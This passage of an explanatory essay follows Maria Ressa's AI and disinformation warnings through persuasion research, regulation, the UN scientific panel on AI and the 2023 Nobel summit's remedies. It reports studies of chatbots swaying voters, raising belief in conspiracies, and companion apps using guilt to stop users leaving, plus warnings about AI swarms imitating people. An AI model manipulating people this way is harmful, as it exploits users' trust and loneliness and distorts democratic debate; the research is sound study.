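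The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Ressa now co-chairs, has taken a stronger position. Its July 2026 report, as quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Studies of the 2024 elections mostly show that fakes circulated widely, which is much easier to establish than whether they changed many votes.

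### Persuasion and intimacy

Ressa's warning centred on machines that influence people by talking to them, not on fake videos. There is much stronger evidence for this kind of influence than for the influence of fake videos.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the typical effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

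A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain to find what makes chatbots persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size, which Ressa had stressed, or tailoring arguments to the individual. The most effective method was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

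The finding on tailoring does not fit Ressa's expectation that personal data would be the weapon. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment, supports her more. It studied debates among 900 people and found that GPT-4 beat human opponents 64% of the time when it had basic facts about the other person and the two sides were not equally persuasive. The British project deserves more weight because it is far larger and covers many more issues, but neither study gave a model the years of private conversation that a chatbot company may hold.

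*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,724 Americans in which a chatbot could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced how well it could mislead people. Whoever sets the instructions therefore has considerable influence, which is a new form of Ressa's worry about the companies.

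The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to one. Intimacy could help with that, because many people already talk to chatbots for company.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 adults, found that heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

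The clearest evidence that such attachment is being exploited comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot used guilt, neediness or hints of something left unsaid to discourage the user from leaving, and in experiments such replies prolonged the conversation. Ressa had described social media companies making a business of holding people's attention, and these apps do the same with a simulated friend. None of these studies documented a government or party using a companion chatbot to win votes.

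### Testing before release

More than three years later, governments have adopted parts of Ressa's demand. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but developers do the testing themselves and need no licence before release. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could in principle cover a chatbot that exploits loneliness. California requires large developers to publish safety plans, and operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the strongest models to share test results with the federal government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

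China comes closest to the vaccine model. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence opinion. Ressa told Bennett and Cuevas that it was ironic for an undemocratic country to have guardrails when America had none, and she attributed the difference to profit. But the Chinese rules also require AI to uphold "core socialist values", so regulators who can stop a dangerous chatbot can also stop one that criticises the government. Ressa had fought a government that tried to shut down her newsroom, and her proposal needs to address this risk. One way would be to limit regulators to specific, measurable harms and allow courts to overrule them.

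Some of the people Ressa criticised have moved closer to her position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Governments could block risky training, a step earlier than the release Ressa wanted them to block. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. His proposal is aimed at companies building the most advanced systems, so it might not cover a companion app built on one of the now-old models used in the persuasion experiments.

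### From the summit to the United Nations

Ressa has since put more of her effort into international rules for AI. In September 2025 she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 initial signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organisers' examples include controlling nuclear weapons and posing as human. A short list of prohibitions is easier to negotiate than a requirement that every product be approved, but it would leave most of the harms she described in Washington to other laws.

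She also co-wrote *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from several fields. The paper warns about the next form of online manipulation, in which groups of AI agents work together and imitate how people behave in communities. A swarm could run far more accounts than the 26 that Rappler had traced to three people, give each its own manner, and change tactics as real users responded. The paper draws on existing research and does not measure swarms in use. It describes their eventual impact as "not predetermined", which is more cautious than Ressa's language at the summit.

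Ressa's most prominent role began on 3 March 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected her and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs at its first meeting, according to the United Nations. The panel assesses evidence on the opportunities and risks of AI outside the military. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants.

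The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. In a statement in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Ressa called the technology "transformative" but said that the forces driving it "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The report covers several of her old themes. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* lists AI persuasion, "synthetic consensus" (the false appearance that many people agree) and the "liar's dividend" (the ease with which people can dismiss real evidence as fake). Ressa had described this last form of distrust in the studio.

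Ressa's position gives her less power than her 2023 demands called for. The panel may not set rules or prescribe policy, and she and Bengio stressed to reporters that their report made no policy recommendations (IPS News). She can present evidence to every government but cannot use the report to tell them to block a release.

The panel has also drawn criticism that echoes Ressa's arguments. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) praises a passage that traces harm to "design and deployment decisions", including targeting and amplification. Ressa said something very close to this in Washington. But Salvaggio objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, a complaint similar to one Ressa had made about the word "misinformation".

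Ahmed (2026) questions the panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reporting close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Disclosure lets governments consider such ties when they read the panel's findings, but it does not remove them.

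## The scientists' answers and what the summit proposed

Many of the scientists at the summit thought they could provide at least part of the remedy themselves. Just before Ressa's keynote, three laureates, the physicists Saul Perlmutter and Donna Strickland and the molecular biologist Richard Roberts, spent about twenty minutes discussing how scientists could regain public trust. They talked about schools, plain language and listening to people, but not about how platforms rank posts.

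### Trust before facts

Their case begins with the fact that nobody can personally check most of what they know. Åsa Wikforss pointed out that people get most of their knowledge from sources they consider reliable, so knowledge depends on trust. The political scientist Hahrie Han noticed this in herself when a pastor asked her for vaccine information to share with other clergy. According to the National Academies, she realised that she did not know the biology of mRNA vaccines either and was relying on "markers of trust", the social cues people use to decide whom to believe. People who reject vaccines have different markers, so sending them more studies achieves little, but the same information may persuade them if it comes from someone they already trust.

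Strickland applied this to the pandemic. Scientists usually argue until they have an answer, but in 2020 they had to give advice while they were still looking for one. When the advice on masks changed, many people concluded that scientists had been wrong, but she thought the public was watching an experiment in real time. She wanted schools to teach how scientists investigate what they don't yet know. Her Nobel Prize was for her first paper, which came in the fourth year of a PhD full of failures. Pupils who knew such stories might see a change of advice as a sign that the scientific method was working.

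The laureates also had practical suggestions. Roberts proposed a "grandmother test", which science students pass if their grandmother can explain their research to her friends. Martin Chalfie wanted scientists to build trust before the next emergency, citing Documented, a New York newsroom for immigrants. It had listened to its readers first, and they later brought it their questions about COVID-19. Marcia McNutt had camped in the Sierra Nevada for 25 years with very conservative friends. She talked to them about climate change by reminding them that they used to break the ice on the horses' water troughs each morning and now never saw any.

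Rachel Glennerster, an economist at the University of Chicago, had the best evidence that communication can work. She described a radio campaign on family planning in Burkina Faso, in which researchers randomly chose which stations broadcast the programmes and which women received a radio. She reported large changes in beliefs and behaviour. The trial supports the scientists' view that a good message can change minds once it reaches people. But because a radio station sends the same programme to everyone who tunes in, the trial could not test what happens when a recommender system determines who receives a message.

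### Ressa among the scientists

On the morning of 25 May, Laura Lindenfeld asked Ressa, Chalfie, Roberts and David MacMillan what the scientific community could do to build trust. Rev's *Nobel Prize Summit 2023 Day 2 Transcript* gives a much fuller account of their panel than the Proceedings do.

Roberts wanted scientists to fight back. He thought money was the main obstacle, since a group spreading misinformation might spend $100 million, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, gave scientists no grants to answer attacks. He was recruiting universities and scientific societies for a joint response. Chalfie repeated his case for working locally.

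Ressa agreed with much of this. Journalists depend on sources who take years to trust them, and she said face-to-face contact had worked for Rappler too. She later begged the scientists not to be silent. But she said the loss of trust was "not a human problem" and blamed the design of the technology. "Why should lies laced with anger and hate get the widest distribution?" she asked. At the end of the previous panel, its moderator, the public health official Abdul El-Sayed, had urged scientists to become "really great content creators". Ressa rejected that advice, as she did not think scientists should have to compete for popularity.

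MacMillan, who joined by video, brought the discussion back to communication. He thought scientists were poor at it, though younger ones were better. He complained that bad news sells better than good, and that people do not hear about great discoveries in their Twitter feeds. Ressa had a similar complaint about distribution, but MacMillan's remedy was for scientists to convey more of their excitement.

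Ressa tried again, citing research by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler on how emotions spread through social networks. She said that if she feels lonely, her friend has a 54% chance of feeling lonely because of it. The published figure is a 52% increase in the friend's likelihood of feeling lonely, not the total likelihood. Critics have objected that similar people befriend each other, which can look like contagion. Ressa acknowledged that others had challenged the work, and her argument didn't depend on the number. In Indonesia after the fall of Suharto, she had seen "really nice people" form violent mobs, so she did not expect individual good sense to protect anyone from a system that spreads anger.

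She ended by apologising for being "very frustrated". Lindenfeld replied that they were "wearing different hats", and asked again about opportunities within science. Most of the remaining discussion was about training and hiring. Chalfie praised an astronomy department at Columbia that had asked job candidates for three essays, on research, teaching and engaging the public, and judged each separately. The National Academies attribute the call for communication training to "the panelists", but Ressa never joins it in the transcript. In her closing remarks she noted that two panels in a row had talked about communication, and repeated that the information ecosystem was broken.

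The speakers disagreed mainly over whether better communication can work while platforms reward falsehood. Ressa's experience is a strong argument that it can't, because even well-trained people can't answer organised abuse as fast as it arrives. But Canadians use the same platforms as Americans, and Strickland thought politics had affected Canadians' response to health advice much less. Wikforss likewise saw a loss of trust in science that was politically polarised rather than general. If they are right, the platforms cannot be the whole explanation. Ressa partly conceded this when she said countries like hers had suffered more because their institutions were weaker. Strong institutions and local trust, which the scientists wanted to build, may therefore limit the damage a platform can do.

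### Romer, McNutt and Helgesen

Ressa sided with Paul Romer, a laureate in economics who had sat on the panel before hers, saying he was right "in everything that he said". Romer had argued for digital signatures. He had also told scientists to stop apologising for regulation, which he called "the only thing that protects us from the abyss", and asked whether anyone opposed the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thought platforms stir up anger because targeted advertising makes it profitable, and proposed taxing that business out of existence so that people would pay again for what they use.

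Romer's first example of disinformation was less convincing. It was an article in *The Lancet* by scientists, including two former US Food and Drug Administration officials, who opposed the government's plan for COVID-19 boosters. Romer called the article irrational and blamed social media for rewarding attention-seeking. But its authors also included World Health Organization scientists, and they were arguing about how much the evidence then justified. A regulator could label such a dispute disinformation, as Romer did.

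McNutt and Vidar Helgesen had responded to Ressa in the studio on the first evening. McNutt said she was struck by "the lack of finger pointing to any one group", although Ressa had just used her keynote to blame technology companies. McNutt instead criticised her own profession for projecting an image of privilege. She said she did not trust a scientist who had never changed their mind about something important. When asked what journalists could learn from science, Ressa replied that journalists used the same process, only faster. Helgesen wondered whether people who seek the truth could offer the sense of belonging that conspiracy theorists find with each other (Rev).

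By the next morning, McNutt had moved closer to Ressa's position. She listed "perverse incentives" among the main lessons of the first day and mentioned the idea of giving technology companies a "duty of care for democracy". She also contrasted commercial platforms with Wikipedia, a non-profit that she thought had controlled misinformation well.

### Labels, corrections and lessons

Philip Howard and the peace-technology specialist Sheldon Himelfarb launched the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) on the first day. Howard said the panel's evidence showed fairly consistent positive effects for two remedies: flagging doubtful content before people are drawn into it, and giving them accurate information when they encounter a falsehood.

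The National Academies described the evidence behind this as a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, of over 4,000 papers. IPIE's *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023) reports that the researchers collected 4,798 papers, but only 588 used evidence to examine remedies, and the meta-analysis covered just 43 experiments from 18 publications. The wider review found support for four remedies: labels, corrections, content moderation and media literacy. The meta-analysis confirmed the support for labels and corrections. Fewer than a fifth of the studies that proposed a remedy reported a measurable effect.

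The journalist Steven Lee Myers reported that the panel had questioned whether content moderation works. The published summary is milder. It lists moderation among the remedies that researchers endorse but have not tested well enough, which does not mean that moderation fails.

The pooled experiments also measured perceptions, such as whether people found a post accurate or credible, so they cannot settle the argument between Ressa and the scientists. A correction's total effect depends on how much it changes people's minds, which scientists can improve by explaining things well, and on how many people see it, which the platform largely controls. Labels depend on the companies even more. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, so labels, one of the two best-supported remedies, lost much of their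 backing from professional fact-checkers on Facebook and Instagram there.

More recent evidence supports several of the scientists' ideas, with limits. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 for the British government. It found strong evidence for prebunking, which means explaining manipulation tactics to people before they encounter them, though the effect fades without reminders. Corrections work best when they are quick, explain why the claim is wrong and come from a trusted source, which fits Han's argument. But a false claim can keep shaping people's beliefs even after they accept the correction. Media literacy lessons build resilience slowly and do not reach everyone.

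Baird and colleagues conclude that no single measure works alone. They also want laws with independent audits and enforcement, because voluntary regulation by platforms has not been enough, and name algorithms and business models as part of the problem. Their conclusions give Ressa's position considerable support, but rest partly on expert judgement because researchers can't test a national law by random assignment as easily as they can test a label.

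### What the working groups proposed

The summit could not adopt any of these remedies as its own. The National Academies state that the Proceedings do not reflect recommendations from the steering committee or the hosts, and Helgesen said afterwards that the Nobel Foundation does not promote particular initiatives. The proposals therefore belong to the four working groups that met on the afternoon of 25 May:

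- **Hope with a Plan** endorsed the 10-Point Plan. Stephen King reported that it had about 270 signatories, and that the writers Margaret Atwood and Naomi Klein had signed the day before. The group called content moderation a "sticking plaster" and wanted to control surveillance advertising instead.
- **Combating Health and Climate Misinformation and Disinformation** split into nine small groups and voted on their ideas. The winners were panels that show how far experts agree on a question, and credibility ratings for scientific journals.
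- **Inclusion Against Disinformation** proposed digital literacy lessons designed for particular communities. It also wanted platforms to give a lower rank to "super-spreaders", the accounts that habitually spread disinformation.
- **Project Hope**, led by IPIE's researchers, urged colleagues to test remedies more rigorously and report their statistics in full.

The expert panels were meant to address a problem described by Anthony Fauci, the former chief medical adviser to the US president, who joined one of the small groups. Even when 98% of scientists agree, a journalist can find a distinguished one who does not and present the two sides as equal. The group modelled the panels on a University of Chicago survey in which about 90 economists regularly predict the effects of a policy and say how confident they are. Anna Harvey, who reported for the group, said that showing people the degree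 of consensus on climate science can move their opinions towards it. Such a panel would also have suited the dispute over boosters, because readers could have seen how many experts shared the dissenters' view without anyone having to call it disinformation.

Journal ratings would help readers recognise publications that print almost anything for a fee. But Chalfie had warned that morning about a similar shortcut, the impact factor, which was meant to help libraries choose journals but became a way of judging scientists. The group suggested that the National Academies or the NIH could rate the journals. The NIH is a government agency, so a hostile administration could use the ratings against research it disliked.

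Some research supports ranking habitual spreaders lower. Ceylan found that a small group of habitual sharers accounted for much of the false news, which suggests that acting on a few accounts might achieve a lot. *It's the Algorithm*, a field study with a web search engine, collected nearly half a million observations of people using results pages that linked to misinformation sites. Ranking those sites lower reduced engagement with misinformation. Search engine users have asked for something, unlike people reading a social media feed, but the study measured real behaviour rather than survey answers. Hallie Stern, who presented the Inclusion group's ideas, herself asked who would get to choose which information is appropriate.

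### The deliberative poll

Perlmutter hoped that ordinary citizens could help answer that question. He said that almost every remedy for misinformation risks a government or company putting its "thumb on the scales". In his view, scientists know facts but have no special authority over values. A group of citizens who had heard from experts and discussed the matter might provide some oversight.

More than 650 people from 74 countries tried this online during the summit. They met in groups of eight to twelve on a Stanford platform that gave people turns to speak, prompted the quiet ones and intervened when somebody was rude. They discussed whether governments should regulate algorithms, whether platforms should open their data to researchers, and who should oversee fact-checkers. A Japanese participant who had strongly favoured sharing data began to worry about how to tell who was a real researcher.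 Someone from Namibia feared that fact-checking might let one culture suppress another.

Perlmutter had early satisfaction figures by the end of the day. About 96% found the small groups valuable, compared with 68% for the sessions with experts. The figures on whether people had changed their minds were not ready.

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the method, called the exercise a demonstration. A proper deliberative poll uses a random sample so that its results can represent a whole population. These participants had chosen to spend hours at an event about misinformation, and probably cared about the subject more than most people. Fishkin said controlled experiments elsewhere had shown that deliberation reduces extreme polarisation. But deliberation takes a long time and needs willing participants, so it is better suited to advising lawmakers than to correcting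 what millions of people see each day.

### What followed

IPIE has the clearest connection to the Nobel summits, but it began with the previous one, in 2021, when participants in a working group conceived it. By its launch in May 2023, it had about 200 researchers from 55 countries. It published its two reviews that July, then a survey of experts, and in 2025 its study of generative AI in the 2024 elections. Its founders modelled it on the UN's climate panel. Governments belong to that panel and approve its main summaries, whereas IPIE is a non-governmental organisation. This makes it more independent but gives governments less reason to act on its findings.

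Work on the UN code of conduct had also begun before the summit. Melissa Fleming explained the code and sought allies for it in her appearances. She said the UN would not be able to punish companies under the code, whereas the EU can under its Digital Services Act, but she hoped the UN's moral authority would have some effect. The UN published the result in June 2024 as its Global Principles for Information Integrity. One of the five principles, "healthy incentives", deals with the business models that Ressa and Romer had criticised, but compliance is voluntary.

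The school toolkit, *Scientific Thinking for All*, is based on an undergraduate course that Perlmutter and colleagues developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Teachers were already trying out a school version when he presented it in Washington. He and two colleagues turned the course into a book, *Third Millennium Thinking*, in 2024. The summit publicized the toolkit, but its value depends on whether pupils still reason better years later, which the 2023 classroom trials could not show.

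The National Academies credit the summit with directly prompting one initiative, in which the Digital Public Goods Alliance and the UN Development Programme called for open-source tools to counter disinformation. The call's organisers chose nine from nearly 100 entries. Some winners were much older than the call, including Media Cloud, which researchers had used for years to study online news.

In December 2024 a committee of the National Academies published a report, *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science*. It defines misinformation about science as claims that conflict with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time, whatever the speaker's intention, and includes disinformation as a subcategory. Ressa had asked her audience in the Academy's auditorium to use the word "disinformation", but the committee kept the broader term "misinformation".
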